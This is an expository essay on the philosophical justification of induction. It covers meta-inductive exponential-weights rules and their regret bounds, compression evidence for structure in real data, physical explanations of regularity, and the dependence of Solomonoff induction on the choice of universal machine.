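The simplest form of meta-induction copies whichever predictor has the best record so far. This often works well, but it can fail badly. Suppose one predictor always says 0, another always says 1, and the environment always produces the opposite of what the copier is about to say. The copier is wrong every time, although one of the two predictors must be right at least half the time. The remedy is to average the forecasts, giving more weight to predictors with better records. The standard algorithm, *exponential weights*, works as follows:

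1. Give each of the N predictors a weight of 1.
2. In each round, forecast the weighted average of their forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, score each predictor with a loss between 0 and 1, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss).

A predictor's weight is therefore always e^(−η × its total loss), where η is the *learning rate*. A larger η shifts weight faster to the predictors with the lowest total loss.

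Suppose three forecasters each give a probability of rain every day. Rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, and η is 1. The weights in the table are shares of the total, in the same order as the forecasters.

| Day | Meteorologist | Almanac | Astrologer | Weights | Combined forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 | rain |
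| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.43 | dry |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.67 | rain |

After three days the meteorologist has lost 0.6, the almanac 1.5, the astrologer 2.2 and the combined forecast 1.3. The meteorologist now has 62 percent of the weight and the astrologer 13 percent. If the astrologer then lost 0.1 a day and the meteorologist 0.9, their weights would be equal after two more days.

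The regret bound comes from following the sum of the weights. It starts at N and can't fall below the weight of the best predictor, e^(−ηL), where L is that predictor's total loss. On the other hand, whenever the combined forecast loses ℓ, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. This step requires a *convex* loss, which means that an average of several forecasts never loses more than the forecasts lose on average. Putting the two limits together after T rounds gives

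regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

regret ≤ √((T/2) × ln N)

With 10 predictors and 1,000 rounds, the combined forecast loses at most about 34 units more than the best predictor, or 0.034 a round. Someone who makes one forecast a year would need a century to reach even 100 rounds, and the limit would then be about 0.11 a round, which could easily exceed the difference between a good forecaster and a mediocre one.

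This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. A user who doesn't know T can lower η as the rounds go by, and Schurz's bound for that version is 1.77 × √(T ln N), or about 85 units in the same example. Schurz first discussed a different rule, which weights each predictor by how far it is ahead of the rule itself and has a bound of √(TN), or 100 units. Sterkenburg reports that, for bounded convex losses in general, no rule can achieve a bound of lower order than √(T ln N).

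The derivation makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so the bound holds even against an environment designed to defeat the rule. Putnam's construction, which always produces the symbol to which the rule gives the lower probability, makes the combined forecast lose at least 500 units in 1,000 rounds. Each of the 10 predictors must then have lost at least 466, because otherwise the regret would exceed the bound.

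Someone who has to answer yes or no can't report an averaged forecast, but can answer yes at random with a probability equal to the combined forecast. The bound then limits the expected loss, provided that the outcomes don't depend on the random choice. Schurz considers this restriction unacceptable in an answer to Hume. He instead imagines a group of meta-inductivists who divide their answers between yes and no to match the combined forecast, so that the bound holds approximately for the group's average loss.

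### The Bayesian mixture as a special case

Under log loss with natural logarithms and a learning rate of 1, each predictor's exponential weight is the probability it gave to the data, so the algorithm is Bayesian updating from equal prior weights, as Sterkenburg shows. By dominance, its regret is at most log₂ N bits over any number of rounds, or 3.3 bits for 10 predictors. Squared error also allows a bound that doesn't grow with time, if the algorithm combines the forecasts slightly differently, but absolute error, the loss in the rain example, doesn't allow one.

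Solomonoff's mixture has the same structure, but with infinitely many members and more weight on shorter programs. Schurz's pool is finite and contains only predictors that the forecaster can consult. They needn't be computable, since a human expert or a supposed clairvoyant can supply forecasts without a program. Sterkenburg defends equal starting weights, arguing that they give the best guarantee that holds for every predictor. If a predictor starts with a weight below 1/N, the bound against it gets worse.

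As in MDL, the weights needn't express belief. A meta-inductivist can use them while thinking that every predictor in the pool is wrong.

### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the regret bounds but denies that they solve Hume's problem. His no-free-lunch theorem also applies to methods of combining predictors, so they all have the same expected loss averaged uniformly over all possible sequences. He attributes the apparent conflict to correlations between the errors of different algorithms. Two algorithms can have the same average loss even if one beats the other by a lot in a few worlds and loses by a little in many others.

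Suppose the pool contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Over 1,000 rounds, the combined forecast's loss never exceeds that of "always 1" by more than about 19 units. But on a sequence of 1,000 zeros, "always 1" loses 1,000 units and the combined forecast loses at most 19. Averaged over all sequences, each loses exactly 500. The combined forecast avoids the largest losses of "always 1" but does slightly worse than it on many other sequences. Wolpert calls this a "head-to-head minimax" distinction and argues that, under the most conventional versions of Bayesian decision theory, it gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

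He also thinks the guarantees are weak for real science, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation.

His last objection concerns priors. According to Wolpert, Schurz wants people to treat all frequencies of 1s as equally likely, as in the derivation of Laplace's rule, whereas statistical physics treats all patterns as equally likely. For 100 magnetic spins that can each point up or down, the probability that between 40 and 60 point up is about 96 percent if all patterns are equally likely, but 21 percent if all frequencies are. Wolpert concludes that thousands of experiments contradict Schurz's prior, as does the success of maximum-entropy methods, which make the same assumption as statistical physics.

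Schurz answers that he never recommended that prior. He had objected to the uniform prior over patterns, which gives zero probability to the worlds where learning has a lasting advantage, and his theorem needs no prior. He adds that Wolpert confuses physicists' distributions, which describe how spins behave, with the priors in this dispute, which describe what someone should believe before having any evidence.

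Schurz has the stronger argument about priors, because the derivation of the bound doesn't use one. Wolpert's point about averages is harder to dismiss, because the theorem shows that meta-induction has low regret in every world, but not that people should care about regret more than about average loss. Still, in the example with two constant predictors, combining them leaves the uniform average loss unchanged, so even someone who accepts that average loses nothing by doing so. Anyone who thinks orderly worlds are even slightly more likely than the uniform average implies can gain from a rule that learns.

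Wolpert also shows that under some priors, anti-cross-validation beats random guessing while cross-validation does worse than guessing. Schurz replies that this comparison leaves anti-cross-validation out of the pool of methods available to the meta-inductivist. Once the meta-inductivist can see its forecasts, the bound applies to that method as well.

### From meta-induction to science

Hume's question was about ordinary induction, or object-induction, but the theorem is only about meta-induction. Schurz connects them with the empirical premise that inductive methods have so far predicted better than astrology, prophecy and other rivals. Meta-induction therefore now favours inductive methods. Sterkenburg, who takes object-induction here to mean the scientific method as a whole, thinks this arguably comes closer to a justification of induction than any earlier argument. He regards optimality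 as a reason for belief and not just a practical reason for using a method, but he limits what it can justify.

The argument needs the bounds for finite numbers of rounds, because infinitely many rules succeed in the long run, including one that makes absurd forecasts for a million rounds and sensible ones after that. It also requires science to have predicted much better than its rivals. With 10 predictors and the learning rate for 1,000 rounds, a lead of 10 units over each of nine rivals gives science only 30 percent of the weight, so if the rivals all made the same forecast, the combined forecast would be closer to theirs. To get 99 percent of the weight, science would need a lead of about 50 units. Sterkenburg leaves open whether science's actual record is good enough.

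Even a very large lead justifies following science only "for now", because a rival could overtake it later. Henderson (2023) denies that Schurz has justified even this much. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* tries to extend the argument from the next prediction to general laws, but concedes that laws meant to hold forever need principles beyond predictive success.

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, questions whether a track record can single out induction. A method that agrees with science until tomorrow and then predicts the opposite has the same record as science so far, so it gets the same weight. Schurz replies that nobody has ever used such a method. He also has a theorem that a suitable meta-inductive rule, by tracking only ordinary methods, can do nearly as well as any method that switches between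 them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This limits the damage if a switch does occur, but gives no reason to think that one won't occur tomorrow. The universal prior can penalise the odd method for the extra bits needed to state its switching date, but a meta-inductivist who starts with equal weights has to keep such methods out of the pool on some other ground.

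Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested that Norton's material theory could be used to identify the good inductive methods in each field. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory and meta-induction can favor different inferences. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. Her inference is justified under Norton's theory because a known fact about crystals supported it, but meta-induction would not have favored it, because at the time the inference had no record of success that could have set it above its rivals.

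### Pools without a good predictor

If the best of 10 predictors loses 0.6 a round, the theorem guarantees only that the combined forecast will lose no more than 0.634, while always forecasting 50-50 would lose 0.5. Adding the 50-50 forecast to the pool fixes this, and the bound on the combined forecast's extra loss relative to the best predictor rises only from 33.9 to 34.6 units over 1,000 rounds. But a forecaster who does about as well as guessing has learned nothing useful. When the predictors' errors cancel out, their average can beat all of them, but no theorem guarantees this.

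As with model classes, enlarging the pool adds little to the bound, and a million predictors would raise it only to about 83 units. Finding the predictors and running them all is the greater difficulty. The pool also can't grow too fast. If the number of predictors grew as fast as e^T, ln N would equal T and the bound would be 0.71 units a round, which is too weak to be useful. Schurz has proved a version of his theorem for pools that grow more slowly than that. Sterkenburg (2019) argues in a sequel, subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, that justifying induction requires optimality even when the pool grows, because people keep proposing new methods.

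Schurz recommends using meta-induction on top of the best methods one can find, not in place of them. He thinks that even a forecaster with good reason to expect a particular environment should add to the pool the rule tuned to that environment, and keep weighting all the predictors by their track records.

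## Whether our world has the structure these rules need

A general rule is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best member of its class, but this guarantee is useful only if real environments are compressible in ways that some member can exploit. Defenders of general rules cite measurements of real data and arguments from physics and mathematics that explain why such data are regular. Sceptics can answer that all of this support already relies on induction.

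### Compressing real data

The most direct test is to run a compressor. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, on Amazon product reviews and on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. They included the size of the decompression program in the compressed size. They then shuffled each dataset and compressed it again. Shuffling destroys the order of the data but keeps the contents, so a saving that came only from a wasteful file format would remain.

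| Dataset | Compressed | Shuffled, then compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

The original order makes the text 53 percent smaller and the speech 14 percent smaller. Random data almost never shrink by even 20 bits, so chance can't explain reductions this large. The true complexity may be much lower, because bzip2 detects only a few kinds of repetition.

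Orderly examples can still have random labels, and a learner often has to predict the label, such as whether a flight will be late. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also compressed labels alone, for a receiver who already has the examples:

1. They trained a neural network to give probabilities for each example's label.
2. They used those probabilities to encode the true labels by arithmetic coding.
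3. They added the bits needed to describe the trained network.
4. They added the code that defines the network's architecture and decodes the file.

They compared the total with n × log₂ C bits, the length of a plain list of n labels from C equally common classes.

Without the third step, a large network could memorise the labels and appear to compress them to nothing. The network for tabular data had two hidden layers of 192 units, with 36,864 weights between those layers alone, so a full list of its weights could easily be longer than the labels. The researchers instead adjusted 250 to 2,000 numbers, from which a fixed random recipe computes all the weights, and then rounded those numbers. For images they used a nine-layer network with 2,000 to 5,000 adjustable numbers. The code took about 2.5 KB, or 20,000 bits. On a two-class problem, a network with a loss of 0.5 bits per label saves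 half a bit per label, so it needs 40,000 labels to offset the code alone.

The tables came from OpenML, a public repository. The researchers made the classes equally common so that a network couldn't gain by always guessing the most common one. For most of the tables, the compressed total was much smaller than the plain list of labels. They did the same with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 categories respectively. A plain list of the labels takes 20.8 KB for CIFAR-10 and 41.5 KB for CIFAR-100, so the code alone takes up 12 percent of the first size and 6 percent of the second. Goldblum and colleagues plot the compressed totals but don't give the exact figures. The savings are still large enough to reject random labelling with extremely high confidence.

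These datasets aren't a random sample of the world's questions. A table gets into a repository of classification problems because somebody thought its columns would predict its labels, so problems that nobody expects to be predictable, such as predicting lottery numbers from the weather, are left out. The measurements refute the idea that real problems look like draws from the uniform distribution assumed in the no-free-lunch theorems, but they don't show how many of the questions people might ask have learnable answers.

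The networks also saw all the labels before compressing them. A short description of old labels helps with new ones only under a further assumption. If old and new examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new examples ≤ error on old examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of a self-delimiting description of the classifier. For a 20,000-bit classifier and δ equal to one in a million, the last term is 8 percentage points with a million examples and 37 with 50,000. Compression makes the bound small, but the assumption of a common source connects the past to the future.

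### Few laws, and local ones

Physics gives us a reason to expect regular data. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) ask how neural networks with a few million parameters can tell cats from dogs quite well when there are so many possible images. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 possible shades per pixel. A list of the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms (about 10^78).

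"Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?" argues that the probabilities people care about belong to a tiny, special class of functions. Physicists can treat minus the logarithm of a state's probability as its energy, and formulas for energy tend to be short. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. A formula that multiplies at most two pressures together has 501,501 coefficients. If each pressure interacts only with its neighbours in time, about 2,000 remain. If the same formula also applies at every moment, only 3 remain. The standard model of particle physics, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, multiplies at most four quantities together and has 32 parameters.

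Many datasets also arise through a series of simple steps. In Lin and colleagues' example, about ten cosmological numbers determine the pattern of density variations in the early universe. That pattern shapes the background radiation. A satellite then records the radiation, along with noise, as about 10^12 numbers. A network with many layers can undo such a process one step at a time.

If this is right, the environment's probabilities have a short description, so K(μ) is small and, by dominance, a universal mixture learns them with little extra prediction loss. But the observations may still be incompressible, as the flips of a fair coin typically are. Lin and colleagues point out that an image usually contains much more information than the process that generated it.

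Simple laws can also be hard to detect. Lin and colleagues admit that discarding some variables from a very simple system, or measuring arbitrary functions of them, generally produces a complicated distribution. Much of social science looks like this. An inflation rate summarises a vast number of purchases, and the reasons for nearly all of them go unrecorded. Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them more than they resemble random functions. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the physics.

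*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) proposes that local algorithms work because they solved enough of the problems that mattered in evolution, not because physics makes every question local. If so, the success of local rules partly reflects which problems organisms had to solve, and is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still takes the physical approach, treating locality and compositionality (the building of wholes from parts) as the two key principles of deep learning.

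### Simple outputs from random inputs

Regularity can also come from random causes if a simple process turns them into results. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, study maps, which are procedures that turn each input into an output. One example is the folding of a chain of RNA, a relative of DNA, into a shape. If the inputs are random, the probability of an output x often satisfies an approximate bound:

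P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, obtained with a compression method adapted from Lempel and Ziv, and a and b are constants that depend on the map.

The bound follows from a coding argument. Anyone who has the map can run it on every input and count how often each output occurs. A code based on these counts describes x in about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so a frequent output has a short description given the map. If the map is itself simple, including its description adds little length. Frequent outputs then have short descriptions even for someone who doesn't have the map, so complex outputs must be rare.

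| Map | Share of outputs that half of all inputs produce |
|---|---|
| RNA chain of 55 letters to folded structure | under 0.1% |
| Settings of a biological-clock model to a concentration curve | 2% |
| Random price movements to a sequence of trading signals | 0.6% |
| Growth rules to the shape of a plant | 3% |
| String of 32 bits to another, through a random matrix | under 0.1% |

The RNA map has about 1.3 × 10^33 inputs and 10^13 outputs. Dingle and colleagues estimated the constant a = 0.32 for this map, so the upper bound on an output's probability falls by a factor of about 780 when its complexity rises by 30 units.

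The random matrix is a counterexample. Its output frequencies are as uneven as those of the RNA map, but the frequent outputs are no simpler than the rare ones. The matrix has 1,024 random entries, so the map is complicated, and its details determine which outputs are frequent. Dingle and colleagues also built matrices by repeatedly shifting a single row. Simple outputs were more frequent only when that row was simple.

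They also require the map to be nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and to produce few pseudorandom strings, whose short descriptions a compressor would miss. They expect many real maps to qualify, but leave open how many of the patterns that scientists study come from such maps. Other researchers have since added more cases. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* includes protein structures and deep neural networks, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* adds time series from nature, but notes that nobody has yet determined which systems have simplicity bias.

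The bound is only an upper limit on an output's probability, so some simple outputs can be rare too. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and there are few such inputs, which limits the total probability of these outputs. Complex outputs can also be common as a group, which is a more serious limitation. If a thousand simple outputs have a probability of 1/10,000 each, they account for a tenth of the total, and a million complex outputs, each about a hundred times rarer, can account for the rest.

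The result is useful to the generalist because it concerns patterns that an ordinary compressor can find, not just patterns that exist in principle. But it assumes a simple map and random inputs. It explains how simple laws could produce simple observations, and we still need separate evidence that the laws are simple.

### Why a disordered gas looks simple

Thermodynamic entropy and compressibility are different things, but Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, connect them exactly. They divide a system's possible states into cells and, following Peter Gács, define the algorithmic entropy of a state in cell x as

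S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

where π(x) is the size of the cell. K(x) is the number of bits needed to name the cell, and the second term is roughly the number needed to locate the exact state inside it.

Suppose a hundred measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, define each cell, and each measurement has twelve digits. Naming a cell then takes at most about 4,000 bits. Nearly all the entropy is in the second term, the standard thermodynamic entropy that Ludwig Boltzmann introduced. One can instead use tiny cells of equal size, each defined by the rounded position and momentum of every particle. The algorithmic entropy is then just the Kolmogorov complexity of the list of these positions and momenta. Ebtekar and Hutter show that the two calculations nearly agree for the vast majority of states.

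This solves the puzzle of the gas at maximum entropy. Four grams of helium at room temperature and normal pressure have an entropy of about 126 joules per kelvin, or 1.3 × 10^25 bits. A list of the particles' positions and momenta would take about that many bits, and no compressor could shorten it much. But the temperature and pressure are the same everywhere and hardly change, so a thermometer keeps giving the same reading, and a very short program can print its record. Maximum entropy means that the large-scale measurements leave as much as possible undetermined about the particles, but an observer who sees only those measurements doesn't have to predict the particles' positions and momenta.

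A universe in this state would give large observers compressible data, but it probably wouldn't contain any observers. Ebtekar and Hutter prove that how much work can be extracted from a state depends on how far its algorithmic entropy is below the maximum. At 300 kelvin, each bit of that gap can yield up to about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules of work. Animals and computers need a supply of work, so low thermodynamic entropy may matter to induction mainly because learners can't exist without it.

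Under the same framework, simple physical laws need a suitable starting state to explain why the world is compressible. In an isolated system, the probability that algorithmic entropy falls by more than k bits is at most 2^(−k), up to a constant factor. So if the exact state of the world is compressible now, it was very probably at least as compressible earlier. The maps in the previous subsection are consistent with this. They turn many inputs into few outputs, but in a physical system the lost information passes into details that nobody records. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the movement from cell to cell has no memory, and it is not yet known when real systems satisfy this assumption.

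### The circularity objection

All of this evidence comes from the past. The compressed datasets are old, and physicists reached their local laws by generalising from experiments. Anyone who concludes from this evidence that tomorrow's data will be regular is extrapolating, so Hume's problem of induction still applies.

In Arbital's dialogue, Yudkowsky replies that evidence would overcome even extreme doubt. Suppose someone gives a probability of only 2^(−1,000,000) to the hypothesis that simple machines built in our universe can predict it well, and nearly all the rest to the hypothesis that observations are coin tosses. Each bit of log loss that the first hypothesis saves relative to the second doubles its odds. The odds are even after it has saved a million bits, and a million to one in its favor after another 20. The dialogue concludes that a megabit of exposure is enough, and that a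 prior below 2^(−1,000,000) is unreasonable. Strictly, the argument requires a megabit of savings. If the first hypothesis saves a tenth of a bit per symbol, that takes ten million symbols, which a webcam still delivers in a fraction of a second.

This process can overturn even a strong belief in a false hypothesis. In one of the dialogue's examples, a forecaster starts out nearly certain of a program that always gives 1 a probability of 0.99, but the data turn out to be half 1s and half 0s. A rival program 200 bits long overtakes the first after about 100 symbols. To keep the false belief, the forecaster has to give a tiny probability to every alternative that would do better.

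The argument is weaker against a doubter who accepts that the world has been regular. Like Bakshi's method that agrees with science only until tomorrow, the hypothesis "regular until tonight, then random" has a perfect record so far. Suppose a doubter gives "regular forever" its weight of 2^(−1,000,000) and puts the rest on a hypothesis that each night has a 99 percent chance of ending the regularity. Both hypotheses predict daytime events equally well. Each uneventful night counts against the doubter's favoured hypothesis by 6.64 bits, so it stays the more probable of the two for about 150,500 nights, or 412 years. The million-bit limit on the doubter's total loss still holds, but it would be little help within a human lifetime.

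A committed anti-inductivist can reject induction forever. Laplace's rule in reverse, for example, gives a probability of (zeros + 1)/(trials + 2) that the next symbol is a 1. On a run of 1,000 ones, it loses about 8,539 bits, while Laplace's rule loses 10. Its probabilities are nevertheless consistent. If its user gave even 2^(−1,000) of the weight to Laplace's rule, dominance would limit the loss to about 1,010 bits. But a user who gives every inductive rule a weight of exactly zero will never change, because updating only multiplies those weights, which leaves them at zero. Such a person can accept every fact about their past losses and still expect them to reverse.

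The dialogue grants that logic can't dictate priors, and that the megabit argument doesn't use computational simplicity, since it needs only some inductive principle with a prior that isn't absurdly small. The argument therefore supports induction in general but gives little support to Solomonoff's version.

Yudkowsky addresses the remaining circularity in his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He accepts that he uses induction when he asks whether to trust induction, and that no argument could persuade a mind with no prior assumptions. He thinks this differs from ordinary circular reasoning because the aim is to examine one's methods with the best methods one has, and to correct any faults. He also accepts that a mind with reversed priors could reason the same way and endorse its own methods. This is a reasonable account of how someone who already trusts induction should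 reflect on it, but it gives an anti-inductivist no reason to start trusting it.

### Environments that defeat prediction

In an anti-inductive environment, a pattern's past success makes its continuation less likely. Mild cases are common and harmless. In the barrel with ten white and ten green balls, each white draw makes another white less likely, which goes against Laplace's rule. The barrel is still easy to learn because its formula allows for this.

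Going against every pattern at once is harder. Someone trying to write the least natural sequence possible might start with a 1, because the simplest sequence is all 0s. All 1s is now the simplest continuation, so the second symbol is a 0. The third is also a 0, to avoid 101010…. Soon "break the simplest pattern" is the simplest explanation of the sequence, and a good predictor will learn it. To keep defeating a particular prediction rule forever, the writer needs a construction like Putnam's, which no computable environment can use against Solomonoff induction.

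Even then, a rule loses little if it gives half its weight to a permanent 50-50 forecast. By dominance, its total log loss is at most 1 bit more than that of guessing. Someone who bets money on the forecasts may not have this protection.

In competitive markets, some patterns disappear because people learn them. Suppose a share regularly rises from 100 to 102 on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy on Thursday, which pushes Thursday's price up towards 102 and leaves little of the rise for Friday. Prices become hard to predict in this way because traders are good at induction. This happens only to patterns that traders can exploit for more than the cost of trading. Demand for heating oil still rises in winter as regularly as before, though a trader who predicts the rise may make no profit because the price already reflects it.

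### Evidence that would count against structure

We would have reason to doubt the assumption of structure if data collected without regard to their usefulness compressed no better than shuffled copies, and if larger model classes and faster computers didn't improve the compression. We would have evidence of anti-induction if rules that had compressed past data well repeatedly needed more than 1 bit per symbol to encode new binary data, across many unrelated fields. One failed forecast or one unpredictable field would be much weaker evidence, since the assumption doesn't require everything to be predictable.

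A short description that reproduces the data proves that the data have structure, but a failed search proves only that the methods tried couldn't find any. The reason is Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which implies that beyond a certain length no program can establish that a particular string has no shorter description. Ebtekar and Hutter use the theorem to explain why the entropy of individual states is so hard to calculate. The broad claim that the world has some structure is therefore almost impossible to refute. A user of a given rule needs the narrower claim that the rule can find structure in a given field, which is much easier to test. But anyone who gives up on a rule because it keeps failing is still making an inductive inference that the failures will continue.

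## Whether the choice of description language decides the result

Even if the world has the right kind of structure, a pattern that takes a short program to describe in one language may take a long one in another. Defenders of Solomonoff induction rely on a theorem that limits how much difference the choice of language can make. Critics accept the theorem but think the limit is often too loose to help.

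### The invariance theorem

Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on the universal machine U. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives the standard proof. Since U is universal, some translator program of c bits makes it behave like V. Putting this translator in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program of K_V(x) + c bits that makes U print x, so U's shortest program for x can't be longer than that. Swapping the two machines gives the corresponding bound on V's shortest program, with the length of the reverse translator as the constant, and neither constant depends on x.

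The choice of language has a similarly limited effect on predictions. Every program for V has a counterpart for U that is c bits longer and so has 2^(−c) times the weight. The universal probability of any string on U is therefore at least 2^(−c) times its probability on V, and the total log loss on U is at most c bits higher than on V, however long the data.

### A machine for every prediction

The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines a string s of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and if the input begins with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is universal because it can run any program, but it gives s a probability above 1/2. It needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine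 needs about a million bits to imitate it, because the translating program has to contain s.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the point to everyday induction. After ten 0s, most people expect another 0. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, but on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. The name comes from "grue", a colour the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to cover green things already observed and blue things not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't favour "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue".

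It is easy to design a machine that favors a grue-like pattern. One such machine reads up to ten bits of input. If all ten are 1s, it runs the rest of the input on an ordinary machine. As soon as it reads a 0, it prints ten 0s followed by 1s forever. Random input has a 0 among its first ten bits with probability 1,023/1,024, so after ten 0s this machine gives a 1 a probability of at least 99.9 percent. If the next symbol is a 0, every program that triggers the rigged output is ruled out, and the machine then predicts exactly as the ordinary one does. The rigging adds at most 10 bits to the ordinary machine's total log loss.

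Muhlstein generalises the problem by showing that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, each hypothesis is the shortest in some universal language, by as wide a margin as one likes. He also argues that no language is simplest in itself. Any language looks simplest to someone who starts from it, because every other language then needs a translator.

### How long a bias can last

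Enough data can overcome a machine's bias. In Arbital's dialogue, one forecaster starts out nearly certain of 1s. The shortest program on that forecaster's machine is the 99 percent rule, and Laplace's rule takes about 200 bits more. On an even mixture of 0s and 1s, Laplace's rule soon gives each symbol a probability near 1/2. Each 1 then favours the 99 percent rule by log₂(0.99/0.5), or 0.99 bits, while each 0 counts against it by log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits. On average, the 99 percent rule falls behind by 2.33 bits per symbol.

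A lead of 200 bits would last about 86 symbols against a rule that assigned probability 1/2 from the start, and one or two symbols longer against Laplace's rule, which has to estimate the frequency. The dialogue's figure of about 100 symbols comes from rounding the loss to 2 bits per symbol. At the dialogue's rate of 60 symbols a second, the lead would be gone in less than two seconds.

Lengthening Laplace's rule alone wouldn't keep the 99 percent rule in the lead for much longer. If Laplace's rule and the permanent 50-50 forecast each took two billion bits, but "always 90 percent" took only 200 bits more than "always 99 percent", the 90 percent rule would gain 1.59 bits per symbol on the same data and take the lead after about 126 symbols. A stubborn machine therefore has to make *every* better rule enormously long. It also has to require an enormously long translator for any machine on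 which a better rule is short, since a short translator followed by a short program would itself be a short program for that rule.

Even if every better rule takes two billion extra bits, the 99 percent rule loses its lead after about 860 million symbols, or 166 days at 60 symbols a second. Its user could set the penalty at 10^100 bits instead, and then no one would ever see enough data to overcome it. Yudkowsky replies that such a person would have to show everyone a ridiculous machine. They also couldn't switch to a more biased machine each time the data overcame the penalty, because that would mean changing the prior after seeing the evidence.

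This is a good reply to someone who chooses an absurd machine, but it doesn't help much with biases of a few bits, which are easy to introduce without noticing. Suppose 28 of 40 patients recover on a new drug, and we compare a recovery rate of 70 percent with one of 50 percent. The data favour 70 percent by 4.7 bits, or 27 to 1. If that hypothesis takes 20 bits more to describe on the chosen machine, the odds become about 39,000 to 1 for 50 percent. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary program text, and two sensible languages could easily differ by that much.

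The table gives the average number of symbols that the better rule needs to make up for its longer description. The middle column compares a 50-50 forecast with the 99 percent rule on evenly mixed data. The last column compares a rule that always gives 1 a probability of 0.7 with a 50-50 forecast on data with 70 percent 1s.

| Extra bits for the better rule | 50% against 99% | 70% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
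| 20 | 9 | 168 |
| 200 | 86 | 1,685 |
| 1 million | 429,000 | 8.4 million |
| 2 billion | 859 million | 17 billion |

The choice of language matters most where data are scarce and the hypotheses make similar predictions, as in much of medicine and social science. A webcam produces so much data that even a million-bit handicap from the choice of language is small.

### Simplicity as a choice of prior

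Sterkenburg makes a deeper objection, which would apply even with plenty of data. Sterkenburg argues that the success of Solomonoff induction in every computable environment does not show that preferring simplicity leads to good predictions, so people are wrong to use it to justify Occam's razor. The success comes from dominance, which needs only positive weights, so Solomonoff induction would still succeed if the weights strongly favoured hypotheses most people would call complicated.

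Measuring hypotheses by program length does not rule out such weights either, since a suitable code can give any favoured hypothesis a short description. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use the similar fact that a mixture with 99.9 percent of its weight on any chosen computable environment and 0.1 percent on a universal mixture is still a universal mixture. Choosing a machine is therefore much like choosing a prior, and calling the favoured hypotheses simple just restates the choice. Sterkenburg holds that the substantial assumption behind Solomonoff induction is that the environment is computable.

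He seems right that the mathematics doesn't justify the razor, but there could still be empirical reasons to trust some languages more than others. The compressor that shortened the Amazon reviews and the recorded speech wasn't designed for those files, so its success is some evidence that its description language suits our world. However, this defense of Occam's razor relies on past experience, which the universal prior was meant to make unnecessary at the start.

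### Neth's dilemma

The usual defence is that different priors converge. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two forecasters agree on which events have probability zero, each assigns probability 1 to their forecasts converging as they see the same data. Universal priors on different machines meet this condition because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Neth notes that they don't converge on some exceptional sequences, but he doesn't think this is a special problem for Solomonoff induction.

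His objection is that nobody can compute these priors. Defenders usually reply that people can use computable approximations, but then the proof of convergence no longer works. Putnam's construction shows that each computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that when this happens, at least one of the two forecasters must give positive probability to their moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data. In a simple case, one forecaster always says 50-50 and the other is certain that every symbol will be 0, so they never agree on an endless run of 0s.

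Neth concludes that defenders can't both appeal to convergence when critics object to the choice of machine and appeal to approximations when critics object that the prior is uncomputable. One could reply that a reasoner holds the uncomputable prior and uses approximations only to report it, but Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold such a prior.

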